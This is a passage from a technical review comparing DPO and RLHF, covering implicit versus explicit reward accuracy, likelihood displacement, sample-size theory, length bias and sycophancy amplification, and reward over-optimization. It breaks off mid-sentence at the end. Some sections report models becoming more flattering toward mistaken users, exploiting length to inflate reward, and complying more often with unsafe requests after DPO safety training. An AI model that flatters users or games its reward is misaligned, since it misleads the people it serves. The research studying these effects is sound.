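In practice, training updates the whole network, so it can also improve the implicit reward on unseen tokens. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a preference pair also raised the probability of answers similar in meaning to the chosen one, while the probability of unrelated answers hardly changed. Experiments are needed to measure the size of this effect in trained models.

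### Agreeing in other words

In their most controlled experiment, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They wrote four chosen answers agreeing, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected answers disagreeing, such as "My judgement: no". They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 80 prompts for 50 passes, and tested them on those prompts and 40 new ones.

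With the original wordings, both rewards were right every time, including on the new prompts. With paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 1, but the implicit reward's fell to 0.02. Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ gave similar results.

An accuracy of 0.02 is far worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned something that favored the wrong answers. It may have learned to penalize an opening "My", since two of the four rejected training answers begin that way and none of the chosen ones do. Both paraphrases of agreement also begin with "My", while both paraphrases of disagreement begin with "I", so such a penalty would make the implicit reward rank every paraphrased pair wrongly.

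That would support the explanation based on tokens, since the explicit reward was given the same wordings and was unaffected by the coincidence. But it also means 0.02 is a poor guide to ordinary paraphrases, where the overlap in wording would rarely be so misleading.

### Larger tests

The same team then trained six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary data, either 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback or 1,000 from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Both rewards fitted more than 99% of the training pairs. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback test answers and translated them into French and Spanish. The table gives the percentage accuracy, averaged over the six models and three runs of each.

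| Test set | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
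| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than explicit ones to token-level shifts, where the meaning stays similar but the words change. The best evidence is in mathematics. After training on RewardMATH, both rewards were 97% accurate on new problems from that dataset. On the mathematics problems in RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, the explicit reward stayed just as accurate, while the implicit reward's accuracy fell to chance.

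The chat results are less clear. The explicit reward was more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, including the unmodified test set. But paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both rewards by 6 to 7 points, and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy more than the implicit reward's. Razin and colleagues argue that even the unmodified test answers differ from the training answers mainly in wording, so the same weakness applies. That is reasonable, but it means the paraphrases add little evidence.

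The implicit reward often did better on new domains. It was ahead on code after either kind of training, and it led by 22 points on RewardBench mathematics after training on UltraFeedback. The paper leaves the explanation to future work.

These results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who used the full UltraFeedback dataset. Their Gemma-2B implicit reward trailed the reward model by about 3 points on familiar data, compared with nearly 11 points here. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, which cover mathematics and code, the same implicit reward scored 72% and the reward model 83%. The difference between the two studies may be due to the amount of training data. Many wordings will be new to a model trained on only 2,000 pairs, while a much larger dataset covers more of them. The number of passes and $\beta$ also differed, so this remains a guess.

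*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark built around subtle errors and differences in style, also provides contrary evidence. It compared 13-billion-parameter models trained both ways on each of four datasets. The implicit reward was 2 to 5 points more accurate than the explicit reward for all four. When the reference model was left out of the score, the implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward for every dataset.

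Razin and colleagues found that the reference model made little difference, but they tested a reward defined without one rather than removing it after DPO. They also tested an explicit reward that averages the representations at every token, to check whether explicit rewards have an advantage because they use the whole answer before scoring it. It behaved much like the ordinary explicit reward.

The experiments suggest that implicit rewards often generalize worse than explicit ones to new wordings, especially when training data is scarce, but neither kind is more accurate on all new data.

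### Is writing an answer harder than judging it?

Another explanation for the gap is that DPO trains one model both to write good answers and to recognize them, and for many tasks writing is harder. Swamy and colleagues use this idea to explain why policies trained with DPO tend to perform worse. If it also explained the accuracy gap, an implicit reward would often fail to identify correct answers that its own policy can't produce.

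Razin and colleagues prove that a model can recognize correct answers without being able to write them. A policy's implicit reward can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one without the total probability of correct answers growing by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. Any positive $\delta$ is enough to rank the answers correctly. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts. A policy that doubles the probability of each correct answer and slightly lowers the probability of every other answer ranks every pair correctly, but still solves the problem only twice in a million attempts.

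They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Finding such a route is believed to be hard in general, but a proposed route is easy to check by confirming that each step follows an existing link. Each prompt described a network of 10 points. The chosen answer was a valid route, and the rejected answer visited the points in an order that the links didn't allow.

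After training Pythia-1B on 1,000 such comparisons, the team tested it on 200 new ones. The implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward 98.0%. The policy behind the implicit reward then generated one route for each of the 1,200 networks, and none of the routes was valid.

This is good evidence against the two-jobs explanation for differences in accuracy. It also fits the explanation based on tokens, because the implicit reward did at least as well as the explicit one when there was no unfamiliar wording. The chosen and rejected answers contain the same 10 numbers, and the test uses no new ones.

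Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves open whether the difficulty of writing answers explains differences between finished policies. The experiment also shows how little accuracy can reveal about a policy, because a developer who looked only at the 99.3% would think this policy had learned the task.

### Accurate rewards and useful rewards

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure for explicit rewards. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both models have the same accuracy, but reinforcement learning gets a much weaker signal from the second.

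Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that a policy can improve only slowly when the reward model gives its answers similar scores. If $V$ is the variance of those scores at the start of training, the time needed to raise the average reward by a set amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong is fast if it scores one good answer much higher than the rest.

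In their experiment, a strong reward model called ArmoRM stood in for people's true preferences. The researchers made a copy that ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did but gave them scores that were closer together. When they trained Pythia-2.8B with this copy, the true reward rose more slowly than with ordinary reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly. In longer runs with these less accurate models, however, the true reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell.

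Explicit rewards may also have the advantage of separating the two answers' scores more widely. On the UltraFeedback test set, the average gap was 1.01 standard deviations for explicit rewards and 0.81 for implicit ones. Reinforcement learning with a DPO model's implicit reward might therefore progress more slowly, even if that reward is as accurate as an explicit one.

Accuracy can also mislead for a policy trained with DPO, because the policy generates answers according to their probability, not their implicit reward. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one in only 42% of comparisons from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. Correcting for length raised this to 54%. A policy that optimized the objective perfectly would typically reach 98 or 99%. The paper attributes most of the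 shortfall to the reference model's wrong rankings, which DPO rarely reversed.

Even this ranking by probability tracks quality only for a while. It improved together with the policy's win rate early in training, but once the policy had moved far from the reference model, one tended to rise as the other fell. A likely reason, according to *Preference learning made easy* (2025), is that the answers in a fixed test set may be ones the policy would hardly ever write.

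### When the chosen answer loses probability

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call a fall in the chosen answer's probability during DPO "likelihood displacement". It is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse answers.

Both kinds occurred in models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that rose most in probability. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

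The cause lies in how a language model represents its vocabulary. A token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability, is the product of the hidden representation and that token's row in the final layer. Training on this pair moves the representation in the direction of the "No" row minus the "Never" row. Every other token whose row points in that direction gains as well. Here is an invented example with two numbers per row, where the difference between the "No" and "Never" rows is (1, 1):

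| Token | Row | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | (3, 1) | +4 | 5% | 89% |
| No | (−2, 1) | −1 | 90% | 11% |
| Never | (−3, 0) | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise more than sevenfold, so the DPO loss falls and the implicit reward ranks the pair correctly. But the policy now usually outputs "Yes". Subtracting "Never" from "No" largely cancels what the two words share, and because "Never" is more negative, the remainder points toward "Yes".

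Longer answers add an effect from the representations before each token. Write $H_w$ for the sum of these representations over the chosen answer and $H_l$ for the sum over the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. The team trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs grouped by score. The chosen answers' probability rose in the lowest-scoring groups, but it fell in the others, and fell further as scores increased. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict this effect. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one.

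Displacement also occurs outside the training pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that DPO sharply lowered the probability of both chosen and rejected answers in held-out comparisons.

### Training to refuse

The most worrying example involves safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each unsafe request and labeled refusals as better than compliance. When both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the better one. DPO on these pairs should have made the model refuse more often, but its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and the rates on new prompts dropped similarly.

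The models already refused most requests, so in more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Such pairs resemble "No" and "Never". Training lowered the probability of one refusal, and some of that probability moved to compliance instead of the other refusal. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Adding ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers to the loss also raised the rate, but by less.

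The experiment compares versions of DPO and doesn't include reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning could give a different result, because the reward model would score any compliant answers the policy began to produce. If it rated them below refusals, training would make them less likely again. But a reward model trained mostly on pairs of refusals might not have learned to rate compliant answers lower.

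DPO often improves general instruction following despite displacement, but the risk of harm is greater when few answers are acceptable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a possible cause.

Later methods are meant to prevent displacement by changing the loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference model and proves that these must meet a certain condition to avoid displacement. SquaredPO, a loss that meets this condition, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little displacement in a version of DPO with an added fine-tuning term, but it doesn't include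 a run without the term, so it can't establish that the term was responsible.

Training on the policy's own answers doesn't prevent the problem either. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method, samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers often barely rose, or even fell, because training also penalized incorrect ones. In models that learn to use search tools, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a slow decline that suddenly accelerates after about 120 steps, until training breaks down.

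## When the rule behind the labels is simple

People may choose between answers by a simple rule, such as whether the name in the answer is correct. A policy that follows the rule can be much more complicated than the rule, because it has to pick every word that leads up to the name. A reward model might therefore learn the rule from fewer comparisons than DPO needs. Shi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for an artificial task they built.

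### A task with two-token answers

Every answer in the task has two tokens, $a$ and $b$. A list of $d$ features, $\psi(a)$, describes the first token, and a list of the same length, $\psi(a,b)$, describes the pair. The true reward is

$$r^*(a,b)=\beta\big[s\cdot\psi(a)+\psi_1(a,b)\big]$$

where $s$ is a list of $d$ weights and $\psi_1$ is the first feature of the pair. Only $k$ of the weights in $s$ are nonzero, which makes it a sparse list. Shi and colleagues also choose the features so that

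$$\psi_1(a,b)=\psi_1(b)+v\cdot\psi(a)$$

where $\psi_1(b)$ depends only on the second token and $v$ is a list of mostly nonzero weights.

A reward model for this task has $d$ adjustable weights for the first token and $d$ for the pair. To simplify the problem, the analysis fixes the pair's weights at their correct values for both methods, so the reward model only has to learn $s$.

A policy has the same number of weights but uses them to choose one token at a time. The term $v\cdot\psi(a)$ adds the same amount to the score of every possible second token, so it can affect only the choice of the first. The best policy's first-token weights are therefore $s+v$, and nearly all of them are nonzero.

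This happens because the probability of an early token has to reflect the rewards of everything that might follow it. For a two-token answer, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}=\log\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid a)}\big[e^{r^*(a,b)/\beta}\big]+\text{constant}$$

Suppose labelers care only about the president's surname, so "Ramaphosa" earns a reward of 1 and any other surname earns 0. If the reference model follows "Cyril" with "Ramaphosa" 90% of the time and never follows "Jacob" with it, the best policy at $\beta=1$ multiplies the reference model's odds of "Cyril" over "Jacob" by $0.9e+0.1$, or about 2.5. With the same labeling rule, the factor would be about 1.2 if the reference model wrote "Ramaphosa" after "Cyril" only 10% of the time.

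The log-ratio for a complete answer still equals the reward divided by $\beta$, up to a constant. But the policy's weights determine probabilities one token at a time, and the log-ratio for a single token depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities.

### How many comparisons each method needs

Each comparison in the task is between two answers that repeat a token, such as $aa$ and $a'a'$, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Shi and colleagues measure error as the mean squared difference between the learned and true reward gaps over the training pairs.

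The table shows how the error depends on the number of comparisons $n$ when 10 of 10,000 features matter. It ignores constant factors, which could be large and differ between rows, so the numbers only illustrate the formulas.

| Method | Order of the error | $n=20{,}000$ | $n=1$ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $d/n$ | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Reward model limited to $k$ nonzero weights | $k\log d/n$ | 0.0046 | 0.00000009 |
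| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights | $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$ | 0.068 | 0.0003 |

An error of 0.5 means a typical reward gap is off by about 0.7. If people prefer an answer 73% of the time, the model might predict 57% or 85%. With an error of 0.0046, it would predict between 72% and 74%.

However, the 0.5 is only an upper limit. The proof that DPO can't do better requires about $d^2\log d$ comparisons, which is more than 900 million here. With that many comparisons, the reward model limited to $k$ weights is still about 100 times more accurate, but finding the best 10 features exactly could require searching about $3\times10^{33}$ combinations.

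The penalty in the last row is practical to compute, but its error bound is lower than $d/n$ only when there are fewer than about 1.1 million comparisons. DPO's lower limit never holds in that range, so the theorem doesn't prove that a practical sparse method beats DPO.

Shi and colleagues state that the lower limit holds for any method of estimating the DPO policy's weights, but this can't be literally true, because RLHF also produces a policy of the same form. Since $v$ is built into the known features, adding it to a learned $s$ gives the policy's weights with an error of order $k\log d/n$. The limit must apply only to methods that treat all $d$ first-token weights as unknown, as ordinary DPO does.

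Swamy and colleagues prove a more general result that supports this reading. Under ideal conditions, a direct method limited to policies that are optimal for simple rewards would find the same policy as RLHF. RLHF's advantage therefore comes from narrowing the search, and the researchers know of no way to do that without first training a reward model.

The size of the advantage also depends on how sparse real preferences are. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement from *Leveraging sparsity for sample-efficient preference learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025), in which an effective reward model on fixed features used 4.2 to 7.5% of its weights. With 10,000 features, that would be 420 to 750 nonzero weights. The ratio of $d/n$ to $k\log d/n$ would then be 1.4 to 2.6, instead of 109.

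### When a model can't represent the truth

A network is misspecified if no setting of its weights can express the right answer, and more data doesn't fix this. Shi and colleagues compare the two methods in four situations, assuming unlimited comparisons and exact optimization. They judge each policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
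|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy can't** | RLHF does at least as well | Either method can win |

Their examples use three possible answers. Suppose these are a short correct answer, a long correct answer and a wrong answer of medium length. The correct answers have a reward of 1 and the wrong one has a reward of 0. The reference model gives each of the three a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.1$.

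Suppose the policy is so weak that training can only change how strongly it favors longer answers. The labels contain no overall preference for length, because the two correct answers tie and each beats the wrong one equally often. The DPO loss is therefore lowest when the policy doesn't change, and the wrong answer keeps its probability of one third.

RLHF learns the true reward and then looks for the best policy available. That policy favors length (or brevity) so strongly that it gives one of the correct answers more than 99.9% of the time. Its reward minus the penalty is 0.89, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

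Suppose the policy can represent anything, but the reward model is too weak to score answers by anything except length. Its best fit to the labels gives all three answers the same score, so reinforcement learning has nothing to improve and the policy stays at 0.67. DPO fits the policy to the labels directly, lowers the wrong answer's probability below 0.003%, and reaches 0.96.

Online DPO, which trains on the policy's own answers, doesn't necessarily help when the policy is too weak. In a version of the length example, online DPO with correct labels ends at the same even split. Its loss still depends on matching the reward gap within each pair, whereas reinforcement learning only has to raise the average reward.

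If the reward model and the policy are both too weak to represent the true reward but can express the same reward functions, RLHF and ordinary DPO still produce the same policy, but online DPO can beat both. In one example, RLHF and ordinary DPO give the best of three answers a probability of 59%, while online DPO gives it 87%. But online DPO receives new labels based on the true reward, so it has more information than the other two.

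Shi and colleagues give examples where the two models have different limits. DPO does better in some and RLHF in others. Some of the differences are tiny. In one case, a more flexible reward model makes RLHF worse, but by less than 0.00001 on a scale where a correct answer scores 1.

### Tests with GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with GPT-2 large on a public dataset of safety-related questions and answers. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and weakened the learned reward model by training only its last block and output layer.

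The RLHF runs replaced PPO with a more stable method, a regression that matches differences in implicit reward to differences in reward on the policy's own answers. The DPO runs were online and used preference probabilities calculated from the true reward.

RLHF did better with the true reward and a weakened policy. Online DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was weakened too. These results agree with the theory, but both methods used the true reward only in the first test. In the others, online DPO still used it, while RLHF used a reward model trained on a separate set of safety labels. Online DPO therefore had better feedback and could have won even if that reward model had been large enough.

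RLHF had a clear advantage when neither model was weakened and the researchers made the rewards larger. They had predicted this because online DPO only approximates the reinforcement learning objective, and the approximation can get worse as rewards grow.

They also trained DPO and a reward model on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. When data was scarce, the reward model learned preferences more accurately than DPO with both kinds of label. This fits the sample-size theory but doesn't test sparsity, because the reward model had no constraint that favored sparse weights and nobody measured how many features mattered. Razin and colleagues' explanation, that implicit rewards depend more on exact tokens, predicts a similar result.

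### Comparing the number of features

An earlier analysis reached partly different conclusions. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features and that the policy uses $d_P$ features of the whole answer. They measure how far a policy's average reward falls below the best possible, without subtracting the KL penalty. Apart from a cost for staying close to the reference model, they prove that the shortfall is of the order

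$$\text{RLHF: }\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\qquad\qquad\text{DPO: }\frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

With 100 reward features, 10,000 policy features, a million comparisons and $\beta=0.1$, this gives 0.01 for RLHF and 0.1 for DPO, again ignoring constants. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model but makes DPO's estimate less reliable. A $\beta$ proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ best balances these effects. DPO's shortfall is then also proportional to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the two methods differ mainly in the number of features.

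When that number is the same for both methods, Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO does better with enough data, because its formula shrinks faster as $n$ grows. Shi and colleagues disagree. If the reward and the policy use the same features of the whole answer, both methods have the same weights to learn and need the same amount of data. With the same $\beta$ and exact optimization, they produce the same policy. The difference between the formulas must then come from the proofs or the choice of $\beta$.

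Nika and colleagues also suggest that RLHF does better than DPO when there are fewer comparisons than features, which they consider usual for language models. Their DPO formula gives this suggestion little support, because it holds only when the number of comparisons, $n$, is large enough.

The two papers agree that DPO can have the advantage when the reward model can't represent the true reward. Nika and colleagues prove that RLHF's guarantee then includes an extra error that more data doesn't remove, while lowering $\beta$ can reduce DPO's extra error. They also extend the analysis to tasks with a sequence of decisions, where they expect simple rewards to require complicated policies. Shi and colleagues add that RLHF can have an advantage even when both models have the same number of features, if the reward uses only a few of them.

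Nika and colleagues ran no experiments. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) uses a similar formal setup to study attacks on both methods.

### Testing the explanation on summaries

Swamy and colleagues don't assume linear features. They attribute DPO's weaker policies to writing an answer often being harder than judging it. Their explanation also depends on neural networks needing less data to learn simpler functions. A reward model would then learn a simple rule, and reinforcement learning would turn it into a policy. They tested this with Pythia models trained to summarize Reddit posts.

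The offline and online policies were both trained with the DPO loss, to avoid comparing different algorithms. The offline policy trained on the human comparisons. The online policy used online DPO, with 25 new summaries of each post and a reward model trained on the same comparisons. When GPT-4o judged the summaries, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

Several other tests support their explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't take a large model. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online training barely improved the results, so having more machine-labeled data probably doesn't explain the gap.

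They also trained the same network to score a summary in two ways. A single score for the whole summary predicted held-out comparisons more accurately than the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, even without a reference model. This supports the idea that splitting a reward across tokens makes it harder to learn, although Lin and colleagues found no such difference in accuracy between explicit and implicit rewards on familiar data.

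If simplicity explains the gap, it should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks:

- For two-word summaries, online training improved the win rate by only about 1 percentage point.
- They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how closely a summary's words match those of a reference summary. A good judge must then know the reference summary, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it. Online training brought no improvement.

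Both results fit the prediction but have other possible explanations. A reward model doesn't have access to the reference summary for a new post, so its ROUGE-L rankings may have been too inaccurate to help. Two-word summaries also allow few of the differences in wording that make implicit rewards less accurate.

The reward model's advantage stayed roughly constant as the number of comparisons grew, which is harder to explain. If the advantage came only from needing less data, it should eventually shrink. Swamy and colleagues suggest that even the full dataset was too small to close the gap. A policy that can't represent its target would also produce a lasting gap.

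Razin and colleagues' test with routes through a network is evidence against using this explanation for differences in accuracy. The summary experiments also can't show how PPO would have performed, because online DPO and reinforcement learning can reach different policies when the policy is too weak.

### Which assumptions hold for language models

The table compares the main assumptions with ordinary practice.

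| Assumption | Likely for real language models? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy writes one token at a time | Yes | The mixing of the reward with the reference model's habits |
| A few features determine preferences | Partly, and perhaps hundreds of features matter | The large advantage in Shi and colleagues' example |
| Reward-model training finds sparse or simple rules | Uncertain | The sparse reward model's accuracy and Swamy and colleagues' explanation |
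| Training adjusts weights on fixed features | No, since it usually updates the whole network | The sample-size formulas of Shi and colleagues and Nika and colleagues |
| There are more than $d^2\log d$ comparisons | No, if the number of features is in the thousands | The proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ |
| Comparisons are unlimited and optimization is exact | No | The results for the four situations |
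| Labels follow the Bradley-Terry model | Only roughly, especially when many people label the data | All the theorems |

Real reward models and policies are probably both imperfect, and in that case neither method is guaranteed to do better. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy is usually weaker than a reward model of the same size, because the policy has to learn how every token affects what follows. But developers often make the reward model smaller, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and a small enough reward model could be no stronger than the policy. To predict which method will do better, a developer would have to measure how accurately each model learns the preferences in their dataset.

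## Length and flattery

Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, but labeler quirks do not. A quirk is a consistent preference for a trait that the labels were never meant to reward. The two most studied quirks are preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user.

### How 55% becomes 98%

Suppose labelers choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the fitted reward for being long is $\log(0.55/0.45)=0.20$. The formula for the best policy then raises the labelers' odds to the power $1/\beta$:

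$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{long})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{short})}\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows the result for a reference model that writes long answers half the time.

| $\beta$ | Long answers from the best policy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

At $\beta=1$ the policy matches the labelers' preference, and at any smaller value it amplifies that preference. DPO has the same optimum. Its ideal margin is the log-odds of the labels, 0.20, and at $\beta=0.05$ that margin requires a log-ratio gap of 4, which again gives 98%. The amplification comes from the objective that both methods share, so a developer can't avoid it by dropping the reward model.

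Training also amplifies preferences for real quality. If people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one 73% of the time, correctness has a reward advantage of 1, five times that of length, so the best policy still chooses a short correct answer over a long wrong one. The preference for length mostly affects the choice between answers of similar quality.

Length is also a matter of degree. Suppose the fitted reward rises by 0.2 for every 50 extra words, and the lengths of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 50 words. At $\beta=0.05$, the best policy's answers are on average 200 words longer than the reference model's. That is four standard deviations, so a typical answer from the best policy is longer than almost anything the reference model wrote.

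### Which traits grow

The same reasoning works for any trait that can be measured in an answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that if $g(x,y)$ measures the trait, its average changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g(x,y),\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big)$$

The trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exponentiated reward across the reference model's answers. In the length example, the right-hand side is 0.48, so the share of long answers rises from 50% to 98%. If the reference model always or never shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait's frequency does not change.

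When $\beta$ is large, whether a trait becomes more or less common depends only on whether answers with it have a higher average reward than answers without it. A few extreme rewards can decide the outcome when $\beta$ is small. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time. Corrections all have a reward of 0.2, while 90% of the agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 1. Corrections have the higher average reward, 0.2 compared with 0.1, and at $\beta=1$ agreement falls to 49%. At $\beta=0.05$ it rises above 99.99%, because the policy concentrates on the rare agreeing answers with the highest reward.

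Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward back to the labels. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers than for correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds of labelers choosing the agreeing answer are above zero. Labelers can therefore prefer agreement in most pairs without the reward being higher for it on average. If they choose agreement 55% of the time in nine pairs and 5% of the time in a tenth, the average log-odds are −0.11 and the reward is higher on average for correction.

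### Length after PPO and DPO

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on three datasets, then used them to train Llama-7B with PPO at a penalty strength of 0.04. The WebGPT dataset contains people's judgments of answers to general questions, and the Stack Exchange dataset uses votes on technical answers. For the RLCD dataset, a language model wrote the better and worse answers under different instructions. An appendix adds DPO runs on the same data. The table gives the average length in tokens.

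| Dataset | Pairs where the longer answer won | Before | After PPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 68 |

Both methods lengthened answers on every dataset, PPO more than DPO. With only one set of runs, the difference could come from the methods themselves or from their settings, such as the strength of the KL penalty. Generation stopped at about 256 tokens, so the Stack Exchange figures probably understate both increases.

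The largest increase in length came with WebGPT, whose labels favor longer answers the least. The arithmetic alone would predict the opposite because it assumes that the reward model learns each preference at its true strength. WebGPT's reward model predicted only 61.5% of new comparisons correctly, and its scores for different answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs and found that the model had low confidence on most of them. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer. Apparently, length was the easiest pattern to learn from the data, and the model learned little else.

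To see how much of PPO's improvement in reward came from longer answers, "A Long Way to Go" compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length. Only 2% of the improvement remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Judge models preferred the resulting policy to the fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the other two datasets, the length-only policy did 1 percentage point better than ordinary PPO. The judges' possible preference for long answers doesn't fully explain these results, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on WebGPT but won only 48% of the time. They suggest that the KL penalty blocks easy ways of adding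 length, such as repetition, and pushes the policy toward more descriptive answers.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) studied DPO with Pythia-2.8B in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's dialogue data and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. The DPO models' answers were about twice as long on average, and smaller values of $\beta$ made them longer. On the dialogue data, answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the training data. The win rate peaked at that point, but the answers kept getting longer.

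Length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers, but had little or no correlation with it on the labeled answers. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO exploits length outside its training data, much as PPO exploits a reward model. Some of this correlation is automatic, however, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token in text the policy generates adds a positive amount on average. A longer answer therefore tends to have a higher implicit reward even if the policy has learned nothing about length.

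The doubled length doesn't have that problem, though its cause is less certain. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the optimization contributes as well as the labels, because DPO is itself sensitive to length. It reports that a modified likelihood shortened answers by 10 to 40% while improving performance.

### Training past the best point

Over-optimization occurs when further training raises a policy's score but lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure. Measuring it requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to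 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs labeled by the gold model. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, usually without a KL penalty.

The gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The gold score followed the formula

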